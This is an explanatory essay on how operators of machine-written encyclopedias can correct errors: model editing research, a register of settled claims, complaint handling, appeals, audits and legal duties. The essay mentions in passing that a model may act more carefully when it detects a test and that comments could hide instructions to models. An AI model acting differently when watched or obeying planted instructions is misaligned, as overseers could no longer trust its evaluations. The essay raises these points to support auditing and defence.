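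A narrower filter could block only statements that Maria Keller divorced. It would still remove true sentences about another Maria Keller who did divorce, unless it could distinguish the two women. It might also miss a phrase such as "after her marriage ended". An encyclopedia can handle this better than a chatbot because its operator knows which entry is being checked and has time to examine the text before publishing it.

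### Unlearning and model editing

Unlearning is an attempt to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain text. The most reliable way is to train a new model without that text, but this is far too expensive for correcting one entry about a divorce. Cheaper methods train the existing model a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted statement. These methods may hide the statement without removing everything the model learned from it.

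Model editing tries to replace one fact with another. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, discovered, radium). ROME, an influential method from 2022, first looks for the part of the model that matters most in recalling the fact, by scrambling the model's internal signals for the subject and then restoring them piece by piece to see which ones bring back the right answer. It then changes the weights in one layer so that the subject leads to a new object. MEMIT, which the same group published soon afterwards, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

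Keller's divorce is an awkward case for these methods because the model has to stop naming anyone as Keller's spouse, and there is no new name to insert. In a typical test, the question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the edit supplies the name Horacio Coppola.

Even ordinary replacements work less well than early tests suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) corrected a model's wrong answers one at a time, then asked the questions again under realistic conditions. Six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier research. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct words as it answered and cut its answer off at the length of the correct one. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which would have been marked correct if it had been cut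 off after "April 1st".

When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, success fell to about 10%, partly because later edits damaged earlier ones. Readers sent Grokipedia an average of 216 suggestions a week during its freeze, so an operator that edited its model for each one would reach 1,000 edits in under five weeks.

Further training can also undo edits. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited facts in a model and then trained it on unrelated material. The model lost the edited facts more readily than those it had learned originally. Edits lasted much better when the researchers left the edited layers unchanged during the later training, but an operator would have to do this in every update. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), further training sometimes produces an answer that is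 neither the original nor the correction, which for Keller could mean a different invented marriage.

### Related facts and other knowledge

A good edit changes everything that follows from the corrected fact and nothing else. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) explains, for example, that when a footballer joins a new club, facts that depend on the club should change but the player's nationality should not. Similarly, removing Keller's divorce should also remove mentions of her former husband but leave the facts about her buildings unchanged.

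Editing one fact in a model rarely corrects logically related facts. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits about well-known subjects and found that the model also got related facts right 19% of the time with MEMIT, 21% with a newer method called AlphaEdit, and 26% with SUIT, the paper's own method.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the model-editing methods ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. By switching off roughly 5% to 15% of the weights in an edited layer, they reversed between 68% and 82% of edits to facts that they had not used to choose those weights.

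*The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a related problem with changing a fact by ordinary further training. The models give the new answer when asked, but when asked to verify the old and new answers, they accept both as correct. If an operator used such a model to review complaints, it might no longer write about Keller's divorce but still approve a reader's suggestion to add it.

Edits can harm unrelated abilities too. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that most methods that change the weights fell to scores near zero as edits accumulated. AlphaEdit did better, but its edits seldom carried over into related reasoning. Models that reason before answering sometimes returned to the old fact as they reasoned, or made up an explanation to reconcile it with the new one.

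*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) reports the most worrying result for an encyclopedia. After 1,000 edits with one gentle method, a model's score on a standard knowledge test had not changed. But its accuracy at answering questions from conflicting documents fell from 59% to 47%, even on facts that nobody had edited. This second test was deliberately hard, with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for every question. Still, choosing between conflicting sources is most of what a model does when it writes an entry, and an operator that checked only the standard test would miss the damage.

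These experiments used fairly small models, so editing may work better on the largest ones. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) calls the ability of edits to generalise "far from satisfactory" but suggests that researchers' approach to the problem may be partly to blame.

Operators can already use a more reliable method. Ren and colleagues also tested a system that leaves the model's weights unchanged, keeps corrections as text in an external store, and gives the model the relevant ones with each question. In a long series of edits to a reasoning model, this system gave the corrected answer 90% of the time and handled related questions correctly 45% of the time, compared with 46% and 8% for AlphaEdit. The external store makes each answer slower, which is a nuisance for a chatbot but hardly matters for an encyclopedia, which writes an entry once and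 shows it to many readers.

### A register of settled claims

The operator can build such a store from its own decisions. Each time a reviewer upholds a correction, the operator records the claim, the evidence and the date in a register of settled claims. The model receives the relevant records before it rewrites an entry, and a separate program checks the new text against them before publication. Keller's record might look like this:

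| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Subject | Maria Keller, architect, born 1981 |
| Settled claim | She did not marry or divorce before 3 February 2026 |
| Evidence | Registry certificate dated 3 February 2026; court record showing that the 2019 divorce concerned a Maria Keller born in 1974 |
| Faulty source | Public-records website, now annotated |
| Decided | 10 February 2026 |
| Reopen if | New evidence appears about the period before 3 February 2026 |

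In April the model rewrites the entry and again includes the 2019 divorce. The checking program breaks the draft into separate claims, finds one that conflicts with Keller's record, and sends the draft back with the record attached. If the next draft repeats the claim, the program keeps the old version online and alerts a person.

Keller then marries in June 2026, and a newspaper reports the wedding. The next draft mentions it, and the program allows it because the record covers only the time before 3 February. If she divorces in 2029, that can be added too. If the operator had recorded only that "Maria Keller has never married", the record would now be false and the program would be blocking a true statement.

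The program must compare the record with the date of the event, not the date of the source. Otherwise, a website that mentioned the 2019 divorce in 2027 would pass the check just because it was newer. A draft that calls Keller "divorced" without saying when should go to a reviewer.

The corrected text can also go out of date. If the reviewer had added "Keller has never married" to the entry, that sentence would have become false in June. A museum's opening year needs no expiry date, but the operator should regularly recheck statements about marriages, jobs and office-holders.

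No checking program will catch every repetition. If it catches 95% of them, the chance that the false divorce claim reappears within a year falls from 72% to about 6%, assuming the same monthly rewrites and that the misses are unrelated. But if it always misses the wording "after her marriage ended", it could let the error through every time that wording appears. The operator can test for this by running the program on settled errors in new wording.

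The register can also preserve bad decisions. If a politician falsely persuaded a reviewer that a court had overturned his conviction, the program would keep the correct account out of every later version. Anyone with new evidence should be able to reopen a record, and the operator should review a record whenever several independent sources contradict it. The full register should not be public, because it contains the wording of false accusations, which the program needs to recognise them, and publishing it would spread them.

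### Claims instead of highlighted passages

Grokipedia attached its decisions to the words that readers had highlighted, and it lost track of many of those decisions when it rewrote its entries in March 2026. A decision attached to a claim can survive any amount of rewriting and applies wherever the claim appears, including in a later paragraph, a related entry or a translation.

It can be hard to tell whether two sentences make the same claim. Keller's record clearly covers "her ex-husband", but it may not cover "she separated from her partner in 2019", since people can separate without having married. The checking program should send such cases to a reviewer instead of treating them as covered.

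Disputes about emphasis fit the register poorly because they often involve no false claim. If reviewers decide that an entry gives too much space to a minor scandal, the operator can record that as guidance for the next rewrite, but a program cannot check whether the rewrite follows it as reliably as it can check a date. For these entries, it may be better to lock the agreed wording and have the model rewrite only the rest.

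### Copies in chatbots' answers

Chatbots can repeat an entry's errors to people who never visit the encyclopedia. In January 2026, The Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then ChatGPT's latest model, more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times (80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*). The questions covered topics including the Iranian government's links to the phone company MTN-Irancell and the British historian Richard Evans (Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*). Grokipedia material also appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude (heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*).

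GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia on well-known controversies such as the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. The Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* suggests the model may use it mainly for obscure subjects with few other sources. If so, chatbots rely on Grokipedia most where they are least likely to detect a mistake. OpenAI told The Guardian that its search draws on a broad range of public sources.

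The Guardian chose its questions, so its nine citations are weak evidence of how often this happens. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) used a much larger collection of AI answers, compiled by the marketing software company Ahrefs. It contained 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24,914,778 of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. But Law estimated that Wikipedia received about 1,600 times as many page views from search engines as Grokipedia. Relative to those page views, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. The collection is not a record of what people asked, so it cannot show how many people saw those answers.

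How soon a correction reaches a chatbot depends on how the chatbot got the text. One that searches the web for each answer can pick up Keller's corrected entry as soon as its search index updates. A model that was trained on the divorce claim may repeat it until its developer trains a new model, and someone who downloaded the old entry may keep it indefinitely.

### What happens to retracted papers

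Corrections can spread slowly even when they are public and permanent, as retractions in scientific publishing show. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and normally marks the original. Jodi Schneider and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of a paper on a clinical trial of omega-3 fatty acids in lung patients, which a journal had retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Other papers were still citing it 11 years later. Of the 112 citations made after the retraction that the researchers could read in context, 107 did not mention it. Only one of the eight databases they tested consistently led readers to the full retraction notice.

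The problem extends beyond that one paper. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined more than 13,000 passages in biomedical articles that cited papers after their retraction, and only about 5% acknowledged the retraction. Some authors may have read the paper before it was retracted, and others may have copied the reference from another article, but neither group looked for the correction, which was available.

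Software can do this checking for authors. The reference manager Zotero, for instance, warns users about retracted papers by comparing their libraries with a public database. A company that reuses encyclopedia entries could automate the same check without having to persuade thousands of authors to change their habits.

### Passing corrections on

A feed is a list of changes that other companies' computers can read automatically. It costs the operator little and can reach any number of reusers, but only if they subscribe. Grokipedia's public feed of edits, which ran until early 2026, might have worked for sending out corrections if it had marked them separately from routine updates. Reusers need that distinction because they may be willing to wait a month for a new paragraph about a museum, but should remove a false criminal record at once.

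A public feed of corrections should not repeat a withdrawn accusation. The operator can instead publish a fingerprint of the old sentence, which is a short code calculated from its words. A reuser can calculate the fingerprint of each sentence in its own copy and delete any that match. This method finds only exact copies, not paraphrases, so the feed should also identify the entry and link to its current version.

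Version numbers help a reuser that does not follow the feed. If a chatbot has stored version 14 of Keller's entry and the site now has version 17, the numbers show that the stored copy is old. They do not show whether the changes matter, and a model that rewrites entries every month will make almost every copy look old. The operator could solve this by publishing the number of the earliest version that is safe to use. If it set that number to 16 after removing the divorce, anyone holding version 14 would know to replace it.

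Direct notices are the best choice for serious errors and known reusers, and EU law requires an operator to tell recipients of personal data about corrections to it where this is feasible. The operator could begin with the companies behind ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, the two products that produced the most Grokipedia citations in Ahrefs's data. It cannot notify reusers it does not know about, but its licence can require anyone who republishes its entries to apply the corrections in the feed. After a serious correction, the operator should also ask the main chatbots about the claim, since a chatbot may still say that Maria Keller is divorced even after the company behind it has received the notice.

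## Designing and auditing a correction channel

Suppose a company runs a machine-written encyclopedia that receives 10,000 disputes a week, of which 7,500 are valid. One comes from Ana Ruiz, who owns a small ferry line. The entry on her business states that the ferries stopped running in 2023 and cites a local newspaper. Ruiz announced the closure that autumn, but found a new boat over the winter and kept going. The newspaper never reported her change of plan, and tourists who read the entry now assume there is no ferry.

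### The complaint form

The simplest form is an empty box with a send button. It suits people who can see that something is wrong but don't know how to classify it, but it also lets them send requests that a reviewer can only reject. When Virginia Belmont first asked Grok to correct the entry on Charlie Savage, she highlighted only a section heading. One of the objections in the rejection that Savage published was that her request went beyond the highlighted text. A better form would have asked her to select the false sentences before submitting.

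A structured complaint form has fields for the disputed sentence, the error, the evidence, the complainant's connection to the entry and any urgent deadline. Reviewers can process such complaints quickly, but some complainants may not know whether their problem counts as an outdated fact or a missing one. The company that runs the reference work could let them explain it in their own words and have the model fill in the form for them to check. They should then get a receipt with a case number and the date by which they will have an answer.

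The company also needs to limit how many complaints one person can file. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes a limit for a system where a model drafts a group's joint statements. Each participant can challenge three clauses per round, with an explanation of up to 100 words. People from small groups get more challenges, under the formula 3 + 2(1 − p), where p is their group's share of the participants. Someone whose group makes up a tenth of the participants would get 4.8. The company could hardly use this formula for an encyclopedia, because it does not know which groups readers belong to and has no good reason to ask. A cap on each account's undecided complaints would be easier to apply.

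People with the same problem should be able to complain together. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recommends this because many people lack the legal and technical resources to challenge an AI system alone. If the encyclopedia wrongly reported that a dozen businesses on Ruiz's island had closed, a joint complaint would let one owner collect the evidence for all of them. It would also show reviewers that the errors might share a cause.

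### Sorting by harm and type of error

The company should review the most harmful claims first and the rest in order of arrival. Handling every complaint in order of arrival would be simple and would stop people from jumping the queue by exaggerating, and starting with the most-read entries would protect the most readers. But either method could leave a false criminal accusation in an obscure entry for weeks. Because complainants have a reason to overstate the harm, a model can estimate the likely harm from the disputed sentence instead.

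The type of error then determines who should decide.

| Dispute | Who makes the first decision |
|---|---|
| Typing error or broken link | Model, immediately |
| Date, job title or outdated fact | Model |
| Citation that does not support its sentence | Model |
| Two people or companies mixed up | A person, unless one clear fact separates them |
| Accusation against a living person | Model may hide the sentence, but a person decides whether to reject the complaint |
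| Slant | A panel of people with different views |
| Entry on the operator, its owner or a competitor | An outside reviewer |

Requiring a person to approve even the smallest correction would cause pointless delays. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system for company databases that lets a person challenge each of a model's proposals before the database saves it. The paper suggests that a future version could correct typing errors automatically if the evidence is unambiguous and the system records the original text, the reason and a way to undo the change. Those conditions would suit an encyclopedia too.

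### The first decision

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model makes the first decision in all 10,000 disputes, and that it accepts 90% of the valid complaints and 20% of the invalid ones.

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6,750 | 500 | 7,250 |
| Refused | 750 | 2,000 | 2,750 |
| Total | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

The model therefore makes 7,250 changes, of which 500, or 6.9%, are wrong. That share depends on how many of the complaints are valid, as well as on the model. If only half of the 10,000 complaints were valid, the same model would make 5,500 changes and get 1,000 of them wrong, or 18%. A company that sees its error rate rise should check whether it is receiving a larger share of invalid complaints before it concludes that the model is at fault.

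People could make all the first decisions instead. At 20 minutes per decision, this would take about 3,300 hours a week, or 95 staff working 35 hours each. Having people approve the model's drafts would take less time, but they might soon approve nearly everything. The company does need people for some first decisions. If 300 of the week's disputes concern accusations against living people and each takes an hour, it needs about nine staff for those alone.

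The model also needs a rule for complaints without independent evidence. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) tests a system that assigns a confidence level to each belief it stores. When confidence is high, the system resists a user's correction until something else corroborates it. When confidence is low, the system accepts the correction even if its own documents contradict the user. The paper acknowledges that a malicious user could rewrite any weakly held belief this way. In an encyclopedia, those beliefs would often be about obscure people and firms, and few others would notice changes to their entries. A safer rule bases the decision on the evidence and on a removal threshold the company has published in advance.

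Ruiz's complaint is one of the 750 valid ones that the model rejects. She linked only to her own website, and when the model reopened the newspaper article, it found the closure reported there.

### Giving reasons

The company could send Ruiz a code such as "insufficient evidence", a standard paragraph or a short letter about her case. Codes are cheap and easy to count, but she would not learn from one what to do next. In a useful letter, the company would explain that the newspaper supports the sentence and that a recent document from outside her own company could change the decision. Ruiz could then ask the harbour authority for its current timetable.

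Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends short letters in plain language for decisions with significant consequences. He cites research showing that people are more willing to accept a decision, even one against them, when the authority explains it clearly. This is a good reason to write such letters, but it also means Ruiz could accept a wrong refusal because it was fluently explained. The company should therefore not treat complainants' satisfaction as evidence that its decisions are right.

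The letter should also list the pages the model opened and the searches it ran. A model's written reasons may omit what influenced it, but software can record which documents the model consulted. If the list contains only the 2023 article, Ruiz can see that the model didn't search for anything newer.

### Appeals and who pays for them

Suppose 30% of the people with valid complaints appeal against a refusal, along with 10% of those with invalid ones. That makes 225 valid appeals and 200 invalid ones. At 20 minutes each, the 425 appeals take about 142 hours a week, enough work for four staff. One of them sees the harbour timetable that Ruiz has now sent, confirms it on the authority's website and overturns the refusal.

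Twenty minutes per appeal may be too little. The ADR Center, which settles disputes with platforms, allows up to two hours of professional work for a basic case, defined on its *Service Fees* page as one user and one piece of content, with no new issues. At two hours each, the 425 appeals would take 850 hours and need 24 staff. A sensible company would time its first hundred appeals before deciding how many people to hire.

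An encyclopedia should expect the number of appeals to rise. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Part of that growth came from accepting new kinds of dispute, but an encyclopedia could also receive more appeals as more people learn that they can appeal.

A second model would be cheaper than staff, but it might repeat the first one's mistakes. An outside body is more independent but more expensive. When Appeals Centre Europe launched, it planned to charge platforms €95 per case, according to heise online's *Social media*. If the platform won, it would pay €90 and the user's small fee would cover the rest. At €95 each, 425 appeals a week would cost the encyclopedia about €40,000, or €2.1 million a year. If its own staff heard appeals first, and 50 of the people who lost again went to the outside body each week, the outside body's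 fees would fall to €4,750 a week.

If people must appeal to the company first, the delay could tire them out before they reach anyone independent. EU law lets users of online platforms go straight to an outside body without first complaining to the platform, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. An encyclopedia could allow the same for accusations and other urgent claims, and require an internal appeal for everything else.

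The operator should pay for appeals, because its model wrote the entry and Ruiz never asked to be in it. Even a modest fee would deter people with little money, including many with good cases. The EU's rules for platforms do not require users who lose to pay the platform's costs. The fee charged to the platform may not exceed the cost of the procedure.

But free appeals can create a bias in the other direction. If complainants choose the outside body and it earns a fee for each case, it has a reason to become known for siding with complainants. CCIA's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) warned of such "forum-shopping" and of inconsistent decisions. CCIA represents technology companies, so it has an interest in restricting appeals, but the concern is reasonable. Letting the operator choose would be worse, because the operator brings far more business than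 any one complainant. It is probably best to assign each case at random to one of several approved bodies that charge the same fee and follow the same published rules.

Outside reviewers need the operator's cooperation, though less than they do with social media. When a platform has left up a reported post and does not send a copy, Appeals Centre Europe can review it through the user's link. Anyone can read an encyclopedia entry, but the reviewers would still need the operator's record of the sources it used. If the operator doesn't supply one, they could order it to remove the disputed claim as unsupported. They should not rule for the complainant automatically, because a minister could then have an account of a well-documented scandal removed whenever the operator missed a deadline.

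### Repair and the public record

A good correction to the ferry entry would state that the company announced in 2023 that it would close but was still operating in 2026. Deleting the false sentence would be quicker, but tourists would still not learn that the ferry runs. The reviewer also has to correct the error elsewhere, such as in the island's entry, and decide whether to add the claim to the register of settled claims.

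Not every decision should bind future versions. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* includes a separate check, called a promotion gate, before a decision becomes a precedent for later ones. An encyclopedia could use such a gate to keep a hasty ruling on one entry from spreading to hundreds of others.

A public log that lists only current statuses would be easy to read, but it would hide the company's original mistake once Ruiz's case changed from "refused" to "corrected". *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of results from tests of AI models, proposes never altering or deleting a record. A minor correction becomes a new record, and the old and new records link to each other. If a record was based on faulty data, the repository marks it as retracted and gives a brief reason. The proposal is untested, because nobody had yet disputed a record when the paper appeared.

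A permanent log would show that the model refused Ruiz's complaint on 4 May and that a person reversed the decision on 15 May. The company should make an exception for private details and false accusations about people, removing them but keeping the date and type of change. It can prove it has changed nothing else by publishing a fingerprint of each day's log and depositing a copy with an independent archive, because any later alteration would change the fingerprint.

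### Auditing the refusals nobody appeals

Of the 750 people whose valid complaints the model rejects, 525 never appeal. The appeals staff do not see these cases, so the company has to look for them.

The auditors draw 400 refusals at random from the week's 2,750 and decide each one afresh, without seeing the model's reasons. About 27% turn out to be wrong, since 750 is 27% of 2,750. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

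1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73/400) = 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points, where p is the share of wrong refusals and n is the size of the sample. The auditors can therefore estimate that the model wrongly refused between about 630 and 870 people that week. The appeals would have given a very different impression. If the staff decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 225 of 425, or 53%, almost twice the true share of wrong refusals.

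An audit this large takes about 133 hours, nearly as long as the appeals. One extra employee could instead check 100 refusals a week, and the company could combine four weeks' results as long as the model and the mix of complaints stay roughly the same. One week's sample has a margin of error of almost 9 points, twice that of the full audit, because it contains a quarter of the cases.

A random sample can also miss problems in small groups. If 5% of refusals concern private individuals, the sample of 400 will include only about 20 such cases, too few to reliably tell a 10% error rate from a 20% one. The auditors should draw extra cases from the groups that the company's mistakes could hurt most, then weight the results so that the extra cases do not distort the overall error rate.

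The sample of 400 will contain about 109 wrong refusals, which the company should correct. The auditors should also look for patterns among them. If the model often rejected a business's website in favour of an old newspaper article, the company can recheck every refusal with this stated reason, including those from earlier weeks.

Accepted changes need an audit too. A complainant who got a false change through has no reason to appeal, and other readers may not notice. In a random sample of 400 changes, auditors would find about 6.9% wrong, give or take 2.5 points. These audits cover only disputed text, so the company also has to check random entries to find errors nobody has reported.

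### Performance measures and how to game them

Time to decision starts at the first complaint. Ruiz cares more about how long the corrected sentence takes to appear, so the company should report both times. The company can shorten its reported time to decision by quickly refusing difficult complaints, or by restarting the count whenever it asks for more information. It could also leave old cases undecided, since the average includes only finished cases. Reporting the age of the oldest open complaint and the share of open complaints past their deadline makes such delays harder to hide.

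Reader exposure is the number of daily views of an entry multiplied by the days an error stays uncorrected. If 40 people a day read the ferry entry and the error lasts 30 days, the exposure is 1,200 views. A wrong name for a prime minister in an entry with 30,000 daily views reaches that figure in about an hour. An operator that tried only to minimise total exposure would therefore neglect Ruiz, so operators should report serious errors and little-read entries separately. An operator could also make its results look better by counting days from the complaint instead of from when the error appeared.

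View counts can be misleading. DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia's own statistics showed more than 83 million views of its entry on Barack Obama in about nine months, but Similarweb estimated only 6.7 million visits to the whole site in June 2026. Traffic may have been much higher in earlier months, or the counter may include automated page loads. An operator that reports exposure should explain what it counts as a view.

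Consistency is the share of repeated disputes that get the same decision. A model that rejected every dispute would score 100%, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The company should send its test complaints through ordinary accounts, because a model may handle complaints more carefully if it detects a test.

Results by type of complainant show whether companies do better than private individuals, or frequent contributors better than newcomers. Raw success rates can mislead, because a company with lawyers may file stronger complaints. It is fairer to compare the share of each group's valid complaints that the model refused, which the audit measures. An operator could conceal a gap by merging a badly treated group into a larger one, so it should set the categories before seeing the results.

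Finally, the company can measure how many corrections survive a rewrite. If the next version of the ferry entry draws on the 2023 article again and reports the closure as fact, that correction has failed. The company should report deletions separately, because the easiest way to improve this figure is to delete disputed topics altogether.

### Warning signs an outsider can check

A stalled correction queue is the easiest warning sign to test for. An outsider can submit a simple, well-sourced update, wait, and compare archived copies of entries to check whether they are still changing without being logged, as DiResta and Robertson did. DiResta said in a podcast about their study, *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), that the bigger problem was that xAI had not told anyone about the halt. Posting a notice on the complaint form would have taken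 almost no effort.

Asking the model whether edits are being accepted is a poor test. After the study appeared, Grok posted on X that Grokipedia had accepted no edits since April, but DiResta suspected that it was only repeating the study. Kate Klonick, who interviewed her, argued that transparency is of little use unless it shows people what to check next.

To find out whether a log has been changed, someone has to save copies of it before any sign of trouble. Journalists, universities and regular contributors could share this work. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* recommends shared repositories of documented harms and reusable tools, so that new complainants don't have to start from nothing. If a site loses its public feed, as Grokipedia did, that alone is a reason to examine it more closely.

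Mismatches between the logged reason and the edit take longer to find. An outsider can look for them by picking 50 decisions at random and comparing each with its entry. If the log shows that a reviewer upheld Ruiz's appeal because of the harbour timetable, the entry should no longer say that the ferries have stopped. One mismatch may be a mistake, but ten in 50 suggest that nobody is checking whether entries are changed to match the decisions. Other bad signs are identical reasons for very different complaints, a log that includes approvals but not refusals, and appeals that go back to the same model.

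### Standards, auditors and legal duties

An operator could adopt all of this voluntarily. Voluntary standards are quick to write and easy to revise as models improve, and a small operator can start with the parts it can afford. The Data Protection Commission also runs a voluntary supervision programme in which companies discuss new AI products with it before launching them in Europe, so that it can point out serious risks. But an operator can drop a voluntary standard as soon as it becomes expensive, and the operators that most need one are the least likely to adopt it.

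Outside auditors can check what the public cannot, such as refused complaints that contain private evidence. They need full access to the records and should draw the samples themselves, because the operator could pick the refusals it handled best. If the operator chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may go easy on it to keep the contract. A fixed term of several years would reduce that pressure, and a regulator or an industry fund could appoint the auditor instead.

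A legal duty binds operators that would never offer a correction channel voluntarily. Lawmakers can easily require a deadline, written reasons, an independent appeal and a permanent log, and a regulator can verify these from the records. Good decisions are much harder to legislate, as the credit bureaus' empty investigations show. A law could come closer to securing them by requiring large operators to publish the results of a random audit.

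Any such law should regulate only the correction procedure. A government that could decide the content of encyclopedia entries about its borders or ministers would be more dangerous than a badly designed correction form. Abiri wants the rules for powerful AI systems to come from institutions the public already recognises, because a company's own appeal body can make its decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify the company having so much power. On that basis, a parliament can set deadlines and appeal rights for encyclopedias, while independent reviewers decide the disputes.

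Outside dispute bodies also take time to set up. In February 2024, no body had been certified to settle disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, and two years later nine were working together. A law on encyclopedias would need a similar period before people could make much use of its appeal rights.

### Existing proposals and small operators

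Several proposals for machine-written encyclopedias include ways of handling disagreement. *Wikipedia, but written by AIs*, a post from two months before Musk announced Grokipedia, would let readers comment on articles but not edit them. Models from different companies would review the comments, vote on or veto one another's changes, and publish their dissent on a separate page. This would make it harder for one company to slant an article in its owner's favour, and readers could see where the models disagreed. But models often make the same mistakes, so a unanimous vote could still be wrong, and a veto could preserve an error. The post also asks whether trusted people should first check comments for hidden instructions to the models.

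*The case for an online encyclopedia managed by AI agents* proposes that a non-profit run the site and give the most authority to the models that have proved most reliable. It warns that agents might run up huge bills in pointless edit wars. Limiting each dispute to two or three rounds, followed by a decision from a person, would contain that cost. *Wiki AI* imagines a powerful correction tool built into a model's interface, citing Wikipedia, which can improve because anyone who notices a problem can fix it. Both proposals are sketches that focus on how models would write and correct text, rather than on deadlines or independent appeals for the people described in the entries.

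A small operator need not pay more per dispute. With 100 disputes a week and the same error rates as in the example, it would have about four appeals, which would take an hour and a half. One person could recheck all 27 or 28 refusals in about nine hours, so the operator would not need to sample them. Having five models vote on each dispute would make the model's work roughly five times as expensive, and a small operator would do better to spend that money on the person rechecking refusals.

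The fixed costs are a bigger burden, since a form, a permanent log and a contract with an appeals body cost about the same for 100 disputes as for 10,000. Small operators could share open-source software and a common appeals panel. The law could require every operator to provide a contact address, reasons and a log, but require outside audits only from large ones. An operator that cannot spare nine hours a week could leave out living people and still publish entries on subjects such as rivers and chemical elements.
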